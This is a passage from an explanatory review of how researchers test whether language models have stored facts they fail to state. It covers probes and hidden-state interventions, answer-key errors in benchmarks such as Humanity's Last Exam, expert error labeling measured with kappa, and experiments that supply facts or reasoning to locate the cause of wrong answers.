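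Probes can also appear to find hidden knowledge because researchers misread the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time and was right on half. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. The score for "yes" was always higher, but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

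This explanation does not transfer directly to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a constant bias toward "correct" would not change it. The explanation also comes from logic tasks, where the prompt contains the information needed, rather than from tests of stored facts. But when the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, one arrangement almost perfectly reversed a four-billion-parameter model's output scores. *Inside-Out* also asked its models to reply with letters, A for correct and B for incorrect. This was still its best external method, but better wording might have narrowed the gap with the probe.

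The comparison in *Inside-Out* is also uneven because the probe learned from 2,000 labeled questions, while the external methods had no training. A fairer test would fit a classifier to the three external scores using the same questions. If the classifier matched the probe, there would be no evidence of knowledge beyond what the outputs reveal.

Bad labels can also produce misleading results. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions in their own words and marked them by matching keywords. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted these marks as well as a probe did. When two strong models labeled the conclusions more carefully, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the simple features beat the probe by 12 to 13 points in a four-billion-parameter model. The probe had partly learned which text the keyword rule marked as correct. *Inside-Out*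 is less exposed to this risk because its answers are short names and its labels were checked by hand.

*LUMOS* includes facts that the models cannot have stored, which makes it a useful control. For entities mentioned once in the training text, a probe on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 84%, while the model itself scored 54% on multiple-choice questions. These scores are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The probe classifies an answer as correct or incorrect, so guessing gives about 50%, whereas the model chooses among four options, so guessing gives 25%. A probe can also detect that an answer is wrong when the model has not stored the right one.

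The control used news from after the model's release, so there was nothing to recall. The probe's score fell to 61 to 64% for this model and to about 51%, close to chance, for the version with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model's above-chance score suggests that its probe was also using signs of difficulty or style.

### Changing the hidden states

Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change a hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Parameters to Answers* with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They distinguish content, the fact that supports the answer, from routing, the information that specifies which fact the model needs.

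Their main experiment used Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers. They paired Kenya with a country on another continent, such as China, and subtracted one question's hidden state from the other's. After removing the part that reflected the continents, they had a direction r that should mostly represent which country the question asks about. They then altered the hidden state h of one question in two ways:

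$$h_{\text{delete}}=h-\alpha r \qquad\qquad h_{\text{reverse}}=h-2\alpha r$$

where α is the position of h along r, measured from the midpoint between the two questions. If Kenya is at +3 and China at −3, deletion moves the Kenya question to 0 and reversal moves it to −3. For comparison, they made eight random changes of the same size.

The direction identified the right country in all 96 test questions at every layer, but changing it detectably affected the answers only from layer 28 onward. A probe at layer 5 would have read the request perfectly from a component whose removal made no measurable difference, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it reads.

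At layer 32, deletion weakened the model's preference for the correct continent more than the random changes did, but the model still preferred it in all 96 cases. Reversal switched 15 of the 96 answers to the other country's continent. Copying the other question's whole hidden state switched all 96, but this method copies the fact along with the request.

The researchers had also required both changes to weaken the continent information in the last layer. Reversing the direction did, but the effect of deleting it was too uncertain to rule out zero, so the experiment did not fully meet the researchers' criteria. It shows that this direction can steer the model, but not that the direction is necessary for the model to form the fact.

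The evidence on content is broader. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, removing the part of the hidden state that reflected the continent weakened the right answer through the late layers. A change calculated from questions answered with "Africa" or "Asia" also shifted answers toward "African" or "Asian", so its effect was not limited to one word. The change rarely worked when the model had to answer in made-up codes, and only one of 11 usable code lists passed. Routing varied more, and in Llama it did not affect the answer over any sustained range of layers.

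These experiments go beyond correlation, because targeted changes to the hidden state altered the answers more than random changes did. But the models already answered these questions correctly, and making a model replace a right answer with a wrong one does not show that it holds right answers it cannot give. Facts about continents are also among the easiest to recall.

The direction that a probe finds may also be the wrong one to use for changing the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting truthfulness and positive sentiment with directions for producing them. The best detector gives less weight to features that vary widely among true statements or among false ones. The best direction for changing the model was closer to the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. This pattern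 appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. If pushing along a probe's direction fails to bring out a fact, that is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

They also pushed three models toward "unknown" on questions about entities of varying popularity. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The push rarely corrected an answer, even when the right one had appeared among the samples. This is unsurprising, since the push was toward abstention, and a different change might still get the model to state the fact.

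*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer to turning wrong answers into right ones. For each question, it copies hidden states from the model's own thinking into a direct attempt, then compares the states that led to the right answer with those that did not. Rotating one hidden state according to this difference often produced the right answer with far less text. However, the tasks involve reasoning, and the researchers needed to know which states led to the right answer to calculate the rotation. If they applied the method to stored facts, the rotation itself might supply the answer.

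### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The missing experiment would correct a model's wrong answers with a change that contains no information about the right ones. Researchers could calculate the change from one set of facts and apply it to other facts that the model has stored but never produces. They would need independent evidence that the model has stored those facts, which is impossible to get for most ordinary facts.

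Researchers could avoid this problem by using invented facts. They could train a model on these facts and then on unrelated material, as Davidson and colleagues did, until it no longer produces the facts but still recognizes them. They would also keep a matching set of invented facts that the model never sees. A probe that reads stored facts should rank the right answers first for the trained set and do no better than chance on the unseen set. The wrong candidate answers should be equally familiar names, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognizing words from the training text.

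The researchers would then change the hidden states and count how often the model produces the right answer by itself, again comparing the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. If the right answers appear for the trained facts but not for the unseen ones, the facts must have been in the parameters and the model must be able to use them. If the probe succeeds but no change makes the model produce the answers, the hidden states may contain only enough information to recognize a fact, or the researchers may not have found a change that works.

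An evaluator could then apply the same probes and changes to ordinary facts, but would again need the developer's help if the model's weights were unpublished.

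## What expert annotation adds, and how far experts agree

Evaluators who can't see a model's hidden states can still ask specialists to examine its answers. Specialists can write questions that a general evaluator wouldn't think to ask, check whether the answer key is correct, and label the cause of each wrong answer. The first two tasks take expertise in a subject such as chemistry or law. Labeling causes also requires evidence of what happened inside the model, which subject expertise doesn't provide.

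### Questions written by specialists

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known set of specialist questions for language models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, created the exam because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, according to the paper's *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

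Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, nearly 1,000 experts at over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. A question could enter the exam only if leading models failed it, and then went through two rounds of expert review, according to Wikipedia.

Selecting questions that models fail keeps the exam difficult, but it also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong keys. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 sound questions remain after selection, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers then have to find the faulty questions.

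The first scores are also a poor measure of how much specialist knowledge models lacked, because the exam included only questions that leading models had gotten wrong. Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

### Errors in the answer key

The organizers paid people to report errors until March 21, 2025, and removed flagged questions. They also removed questions that were too easy to look up. According to Scale AI, they used models with web search to find candidates, checked these by hand, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool.

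FutureHouse, an outside research organization, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature, and concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

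If all of those answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge of chemistry and biology would score only about 71% on these questions. An evaluator who trusted the answer key would count the other 29% as gaps in the model's knowledge. The real effect is probably smaller, because some answers were misleading rather than wrong, and published papers sometimes contradict each other. The figure does not cover other subjects, such as mathematics.

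The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The two organizations cleaned up the original questions with input from research communities and divided the set equally between reasoning and knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported overall scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%.

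The lower scores on knowledge are only weak evidence that knowledge is these models' main weakness. The knowledge questions may be harder, or their answer key may still contain more errors. The difference between the two models is more informative, because both answered the same questions and were graded with the same key. With 500 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points, so the gap of eight probably reflects a real difference. Opus 5.5 may have stored more of the facts, or it may just be better at recalling them.

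Some wrong answers on HLE-Diamond have nothing to do with knowledge. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include images. A model that can't process images receives only the text, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000.

### Generated questions that people check

AA-Omniscience and WikiProfile use a model to generate questions from documents, so a reviewer can compare each answer with its source. An expert who writes a question for Humanity's Last Exam may rely on knowledge that is scattered across many papers or not written down. The organizers also removed questions that were easy to answer by searching, which left those whose answers are hardest to verify.

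Generated questions contain errors too. When Artificial Analysis cleaned up AA-Omniscience, models' net scores fell by an average of two points and a median of 0.6. Errors could still have been common despite this small change, because correcting answer keys tends to raise scores and may have partly offset the drop from removing easy questions.

Specialists are probably most useful on subjects that generated questions cover poorly. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to collecting training data in *Thomson*, their report on a model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work. They directed subject-matter experts toward areas that the existing training data covered thinly. An evaluator could choose topics for new test questions in the same way. Thin coverage shows only where facts are likely to be missing, so the evaluator would still have to use the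 questions to check whether they are.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

When two experts label the causes of the same errors, some of their labels will match by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of errors on which the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each expert assigned labels at random, using each label as often as that expert actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

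Suppose two experts label 100 wrong answers as either missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

| | Expert B: missing knowledge | Expert B: faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: missing knowledge | 40 | 10 |
| Expert A: faulty reasoning | 10 | 40 |

The experts agree on 80 of the 100. Each expert uses each label half the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

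The same 80% agreement can also be worse than chance. If each expert labels 90 of the 100 errors as missing knowledge, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and kappa is −0.11. The percentage of matching labels is therefore a poor measure of agreement when one label is much more common than the others.

Kappa measures whether experts' labels are consistent, not whether they are correct. Two experts may agree perfectly and still be wrong if both assume that every confident false statement comes from a missing fact.

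### Two medical studies of wrong answers

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, achieved high agreement with human labelers. They tested seven models on 67 difficult cases from printed Chinese casebooks, excluding any case they could find online. Each model diagnosed every case four times, and 928 of the 1,876 responses were wrong. Two senior gastroenterologists sorted these into five types: lack of knowledge, ignoring key clues, misinterpreting key clues, inadequate diagnostic reasoning, and refusal to answer.

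The annotators' kappa was 0.859, and they settled 77 disputed cases through discussion. If these were their only disagreements, they had agreed on about 92% of the responses, compared with about 41% expected by chance.

The gastroenterologists attributed 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's errors to lack of knowledge, but only 4.2% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These models are now old, but the study still illustrates how the labeling method can affect the result. On the same cases, five physicians attributed 64.3% of their own errors to lack of knowledge. Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that advanced models could make up for the limits of physicians' knowledge.

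However, the comparison is uneven because physicians can often remember whether they had ever heard of a disease, while the gastroenterologists who labeled the models' errors had only the text of the responses. A response that lists five or six possible diagnoses makes the model look knowledgeable even if it has stored nothing that connects the right disease to the patient's symptoms.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 wrong answers from GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Claude Opus then labeled each error by reading the explanation that came with the answer and choosing one main cause from a list of eight.

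| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 99 | 39.1% |
| Reasoning error | 68 | 26.9% |
| Confusion between very similar options | 36 | 14.2% |
| Dependence on an image | 21 | 8.3% |
| Misread case description | 13 | 5.1% |
| Flawed question or answer key | 12 | 4.7% |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1.6% |
| Problem with Spanish | 0 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet labeled 231 of the same errors, and its kappa with Opus was only 0.43. If Sonnet used the labels about as often as Opus did, the two models agreed on about 58% of the errors, compared with about 26% expected by chance. For roughly four errors in ten, the supposed cause depended on which model labeled it. The paper's range of 34 to 45% for the share of knowledge gaps reflects only the size of the sample, not the disagreement between the labelers.

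Three model judges agreed much more closely (0.76) on a subset of 59 errors from the medicine and nursing exams. But no clinician checked the labels, and the judges belonged to the same family as most of the models that made the errors. García-Hidalgo and colleagues treat the labels as descriptions of the explanations, not of what happened inside the models.

The categories also overlap. A model that confuses two similar options may lack the fact that distinguishes them, and a hallucinated detail may fill a gap in its knowledge. With different definitions, the share of knowledge gaps could be much higher or lower than 39%.

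### Why an explanation can be misleading

A model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with "The Stone Roses" and explains that they were a leading Manchester band of the time. An expert may label this faulty reasoning, because the model appears to have drawn a bad conclusion from a true fact. But the model may have failed to recall Oasis, guessed another band, and then generated a plausible reason. Even if the expert correctly labels the error a knowledge problem, the explanation doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the parameters or stored but unrecalled.

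Sometimes the explanation isn't for the answer that researchers originally marked wrong. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) first tested five models on 114 Swiss exam questions, asking only for the letter of the answer. They then took the questions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered incorrectly, asked them again, this time requesting an explanation, and analyzed the ones the models got wrong a second time.

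Two doctors and a medical student found several explanations with correct facts but a wrong conclusion. These may well be reasoning errors, but an explanation of the model's second answer can't show what caused its first. The reviewers also had a category for misunderstandings of the local context, such as how Swiss hospitals work, which an evaluator could just as well call missing knowledge. Their review was more clearly useful for checking the exam, since it revealed three imprecise questions.

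False statements in a response are not always the reason for a wrong answer either. In the gastroenterology study, physicians found invented symptoms, test results or other details in 685 of the 1,876 responses, but the presence of such details was only weakly correlated with wrong answers (at most 0.128 for any model).

Experts can also notice when a model has relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested models on 223 tasks from professional work. In one, a job candidate mentions a competing offer, and a good answer must consider whether the candidate could easily have made it up. Models often took such claims at face value, although they could explain the relevant idea from game theory when asked about it directly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognized the underlying problem in only 27.9% of the tasks.

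KWBench leaves less room for guessing why a model failed. Every model had a tool for running code, so arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. Each task also came with a practitioner-reviewed description of the mistakes its creators expected, which makes it harder to invent a cause after reading the answer. But the test doesn't entirely rule out missing knowledge, because a model may know the general idea and still lack some specific knowledge of how salary negotiations usually go.

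### A procedure for labeling errors

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by planning the work in stages:

1. **Draft and screen the guideline.** Specialists first remove questions with faulty keys, so that they don't look for the cause of an error the model never made. They then define each label by the evidence it requires and try the definitions on a few dozen errors. For example, they might use "missing knowledge" only if the model fails a direct question about the fact. The guideline should include a "cannot tell" label.
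2. **Calibrate.** Every specialist labels the same practice batch. They compare their choices, rewrite unclear definitions, and repeat this with a new batch until agreement stops improving. They leave the practice labels out of the results.
3. **Label independently.** Two specialists label each remaining error without seeing the other's choice or the name of the model. The evaluator calculates kappa at this point, because agreement after a discussion is no longer independent.
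4. **Discuss only the disagreements.** The specialists settle what they can and mark the rest as unresolved. The evaluator keeps the original labels and reports how many changed.

The last step saves a lot of time. In the gastroenterology study, the two labelers had to discuss only 77 of 928 responses. But this step does not catch mistakes that both specialists made, so a third specialist should label a random sample of the errors on which they agreed.

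### Whether models can replace the specialists

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had six models label 1,000 texts from five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, and compared their labels with those of human experts. The four models without built-in thinking each averaged between 64 and 69% accuracy. Accuracy varied widely by task, from 43% for one model on one legal dataset to 86.5% for another model on the other legal dataset. When the researchers asked these four models to reason step by step, each model's average accuracy fell slightly.

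Groups of three models did better when they could read each other's reasons and revise their labels. By the end of the discussion they agreed almost perfectly, but sometimes on the wrong label, even when one of them had proposed the correct one at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. Newer models would probably score higher, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that their labels are correct.

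Models may be more useful for finding the cases that need a specialist. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months revising a codebook, the written rules for assigning labels. The researchers went back to its earliest version and had six models use it to label 6,595 statements. For each statement, they measured the disagreement as

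$$D=\frac{-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. With six models, D is 0 if all of them agree, about 0.25 if one dissents, about 0.61 if they split evenly among three labels, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

In the most successful version, experts labeled statements that had high disagreement and explained their choices, and a language model used these explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models that followed the new codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. When experts instead answered general questions about the unclear cases, the best result was 60.5%. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without expert labels made it worse.

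The experts spent only a few more hours on this, but they already knew the task well, so newcomers might need longer. Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the models' labels differed from the experts'. The study was also about tutoring, where an expert can see in the transcript what the tutor did, while the cause of a model's error isn't visible in the same way.

Selecting cases by disagreement also means that experts never see errors that all the models make in the same way. This is a particular risk when the models come from one developer, as the judges in the Spanish study did. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using models from several developers and having experts review a random sample of unanimous cases.

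### How to test an error label

An expert's label is more credible if it predicts results the expert couldn't see. If an expert attributes an error to missing knowledge, the model should also fail when asked about the fact directly in several wordings. Supplying the missing fact should correct these errors more often than it corrects errors labeled as faulty reasoning. Experts should commit to their labels before anyone runs these checks, and whoever runs the checks shouldn't know the labels.

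Researchers could also test the labelers on errors with known causes. They could train a model on some invented facts, leave out others, and ask questions that require combining two facts. If the model fails a question because one of the facts was left out, the cause is missing knowledge. For comparison, they would need failures where the prompt contains both facts and the model still combines them incorrectly.

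The labelers would then read an equal mix of both kinds of failure and try to tell them apart from the answers and explanations alone. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If experienced labelers scored close to that, their labels for ordinary errors would deserve little trust, even with a kappa of 0.859.

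## Telling a missing fact from faulty reasoning

A model's explanation is weak evidence of why its answer was wrong, and so are error labels that people base on that explanation. An evaluator can get stronger evidence by changing one thing about the question, asking it again and checking whether the answer improves.

A model asked how old Liam Gallagher was when Oasis first played the Boardwalk might answer 19 instead of 18. An evaluator can then repeat the question with the dates of Gallagher's birth and the gig in the prompt, or ask for each date separately. They can also test whether the model knows that an age goes up only on the birthday, separately from whether it applies this rule. If the training text is public, they can search it for the dates.

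### Supplying the fact and asking again

In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on 200 finance problems that each need a single formula. In one, the model has to calculate the compound annual growth rate of a fund that grows from 50,000 to 67,000 yuan between the start of 2022 and April 2025. The researchers asked each question unchanged, then with a list of the relevant quantities and their values, and finally with the formula as well. They added irrelevant information to the prompts that gave less help, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

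| Model | Question only | With values | With values and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge is often the root cause of failed reasoning. But the first gain, of 14 to 16 points, is poor evidence for this because the values mostly repeat information from the question. In the fund example, the list also gives the period as three years, although the dates are about three years and three months apart. A model that used the exact dates would get about 9.4% and be marked wrong, since the answer key has 10.24%. Only the second gain, of 12 to 13.5 points, comes from supplying a formula.

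Their main test has 9,782 questions based on nine finance textbooks. A judge model finds the first wrong step in an answer and writes down the knowledge that seems to be missing. The tested model receives this note and tries again. The error counts as missing knowledge if the new answer is right or goes wrong only at a later step, and as faulty reasoning if the model fails at the same step.

By this rule, the published scores imply that missing knowledge caused about 53% of DeepSeek-R1's errors, 48% of GPT-4o's and 42% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Yet Dou and colleagues argue that knowledge is no longer the main obstacle for the best models. They base this on a separate knowledge score that counts each concept only once, however many questions a model gets wrong for not knowing it.

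The rule probably overstates how often errors come from missing knowledge. In one published example, a model calculated a monthly loan payment using the annual interest rate. The judge's note was that the calculation needs the monthly rate, "not the annual interest rate". A model that knew this but overlooked it would also correct its answer after reading the note. The procedure also doesn't have the model try again without the note, so it can't show how many errors would disappear by chance.

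### Supplying the whole source page

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives the model the page that contains the answer. Each of its 9,045 questions asks for a list of three to ten items from a Wikipedia table. A simple question might ask which Bruno Mars songs received a certain nomination, while a complex one asks which awards *John Wick: Chapter 4* was nominated for in the stunts category, with the recipient and result for each. Software pairs each item in the model's list with the closest reference item, and a grader model marks the pairs. Omissions and wrong additions both lower the score.

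GPT-5.4 had the best closed-book score without thinking, 36.5 out of 100. The researchers then gave nine other models the source page. These are the results for four of them.

| Model | Simple, closed-book | Complex, closed-book | Simple, with page | Complex, with page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.2 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 | 7.3 | 83.2 | 76.6 |
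| Ministral 3 3B | 5.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 28.7 |

Across the nine models, the page raised the overall score by 34 to 65 points, far more than thinking did. For Opus 4.6, it reduced the gap between simple and complex questions from about 21 points to three, so the complex questions were harder mainly because they required more facts. For the smallest model, the gap grew from about five points to 15, so that model also has trouble picking out and organizing the facts it is given.

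The large gains show that the facts were unavailable to the models when they answered, but not whether the models had stored them. Besides supplying the facts, the page presents them in a table, so the model can copy the right rows, and shows which items the answer key will accept. In the closed-book test, a model loses points for naming a real award that is missing from the table. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found errors in only 1.7% of 481 answers they audited, but they checked them against the same tables.

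### When the model already knew the supplied fact

Supplying a fact to a model also reveals that the fact is relevant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, found signs that this matters. They had DeepSeek-R1 extract general facts that didn't give away the answer from a model's written reasoning about a science question. They then placed those facts before the question and asked a model to answer it.

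Without added facts, Qwen2.5 7B scored 35.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 34.2% when given facts from its own reasoning, so extra text alone did not help. It scored 47.2% when given facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The researchers also trained a version of Qwen on mathematical reasoning only. They asked both models about the facts in this version's reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The original model got 82.5% right and the mathematics version 81.5%, so the extra training had apparently not added these facts. But the original model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given the facts from the mathematics version's reasoning, and 59.0% when given those from its own.

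Much of that gain probably came from pointing the model to facts it already had, and an evaluator would be wrong to count those repaired answers as missing knowledge. But the original model failed about 18% of the questions about the facts, so some may have been new to it.

### Asking for each fact separately

If a model gives both dates correctly when asked for each, but still gets Gallagher's age wrong, it hasn't simply failed to store the dates. Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for such failures in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it can answer every step separately.

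*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the gap on four tasks. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before answering. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

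Part of the gap may still come from failed recall, because a model that produces a date once may not produce it again in the middle of a longer task. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore counts an error as a failure to combine facts only if the model answers each sub-question correctly and gives consistent answers to several wordings of each fact. After training on questions with a certain number of steps, most of these failures disappeared on questions with that many steps, but performance improved only a little on questions with slightly more or fewer.

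In a controlled experiment, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on facts about people from a set of 100,000. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts about a held-out group, but in most set-ups they rarely gave correct answers to questions such as when a person's friend was born. They failed even when they could name the friend and give that friend's birthday.

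Recent large models can combine some facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step questions. The questions use facts that models already know, so most of the failures are probably not caused by missing facts.

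### Testing a rule and its application

Some questions depend on a general rule more than on a particular fact. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, paired clinical reasoning questions with checks on the rule behind each one. One question describes a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and then states that the drug will help her and protect her kidneys. The model has to decide whether the statement follows from the description, contradicts it, or does neither. In one check, the model judges whether it is true or false that the dose is unsafe because of her kidney disease. In the other, it judges the opposite claim.

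Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the checks and 25% on the reasoning questions. They averaged 4% on the type of question in the metformin example. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models often have the clinical knowledge but cannot apply it reliably.

The measured difference is probably too large. The checks name the relevant rule, so the model only has to recognize it, whereas it has to think of the rule itself to answer the reasoning questions. Guessing also scores 50% on the checks but only about 33% on the reasoning questions, which have three possible labels. The sample is also small, with ten questions of each of the four types.

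An average below the level of guessing suggests a problem with the labels. In another question, 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a drug, and there was no comparison group. The model must judge the statement that the drug speeds up healing. The paper's template labels such statements as contradictions, but the paper defines a contradiction as two descriptions that cannot both be true. The drug may well speed up healing, so "neither" is the right answer, and the paper praises a model for giving it. Some of the supposed reasoning failures may therefore be correct answers. This could also help explain why the models gave the same label about 87% of the time when asked repeatedly.

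Pairing would work better if both parts used the same format. An evaluator could ask an open question about the rule ("Is metformin safe with severe kidney disease?") and then one about the patient. Clinicians would have to check both answer keys.

### Checking the training text

All of these tests use a model's answers to infer what it has stored. With an open model, researchers can also check whether the fact was in the training text. *NanoKnow* does this for two sets of questions and nanochat's training text, which has about 97 million documents. For each question, a keyword search finds 100 candidate documents, and software looks for the exact answer in them. A language model then reads the surrounding text and rejects coincidental matches, such as a document about Icelandic musicians that mentions Rihanna.

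By this method, the training text contained the answers to 66.2% of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 70.9% of 10,570 from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the exact answer. On Natural Questions, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the questions whose answers were found in the training text and 0.8% of the others. On SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%.

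These figures also imply that about 61% of the model's wrong answers on Natural Questions were about facts that appeared in the training text. A developer who responded to every error by adding documents would often add facts that were already there. More repetition might still help. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five.

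A fact can be in the training text without being stored in the parameters, so the 61% includes both facts that the model never learned and facts it couldn't recall. A failed search also doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the training text, because the answer may be worded differently or be in a document outside the top 100. Some unsupported questions are themselves faulty, such as one asking who won "last year's" college basketball championship. The method is most useful for testing other methods. If an evaluator's tests often attributed errors on unsupported questions to faulty reasoning, the tests would be flawed.

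### Sorting 100 wrong answers

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong with thinking turned off. An evaluator then asks each question again with the needed fact in the prompt, with thinking turned on, and with both.

| What repairs the answer | Answers | Likely cause | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supplied fact | 30 | The fact is missing, or thinking could not recall it | The prompt showed which fact was relevant |
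| Only thinking | 15 | Faulty reasoning | Thinking recalled a second fact that the question needs |
| Either one alone | 20 | The model stored the fact but failed to recall it | The model worked out the fact or guessed |
| Only the two together | 20 | An unavailable fact and difficult reasoning | One of the two would have worked on another attempt |
| Nothing | 15 | Reasoning the model can't do | A faulty answer key, or a fact the model ignored |

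Supplying facts repairs 50 answers, but thinking alone also repairs 20 of those, which suggests that the model had stored many of the facts. An evaluator who only supplied facts would miss this and might blame all 50 errors on missing knowledge. Thinking repairs 35 answers in total, but that number isn't a count of reasoning errors either, because thinking can aid both recall and reasoning.

The 20 answers that need both changes don't have a single cause. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,800 multiple-choice questions in *KnowledgeBerg* and found that supplying the facts and prompting for reasoning helped much more together than separately. To compare groups of constellations, for example, a model needs the full list of 88 and then has to sort and count them. Eleven open models averaged 31.9% with the plain question, 33.9% with the complete list supplied, 34.1% when told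 to reason step by step, and 46.8% with both.

The separate gains add up to about four points, while the combined gain is almost 15. Either test alone would have suggested that the part of the problem it measured hardly mattered. Assigning a percentage of the combined gain to knowledge also makes little sense, because most of that gain appears only when the model has both the list and the space to work through it.

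A wrong answer that nothing corrects isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models the facts they needed and checked whether their reasoning used them. In 7.9 to 14.6% of cases, the reasoning left out a required fact that was in the prompt. This happened with facts the models already knew as well as with new ones.

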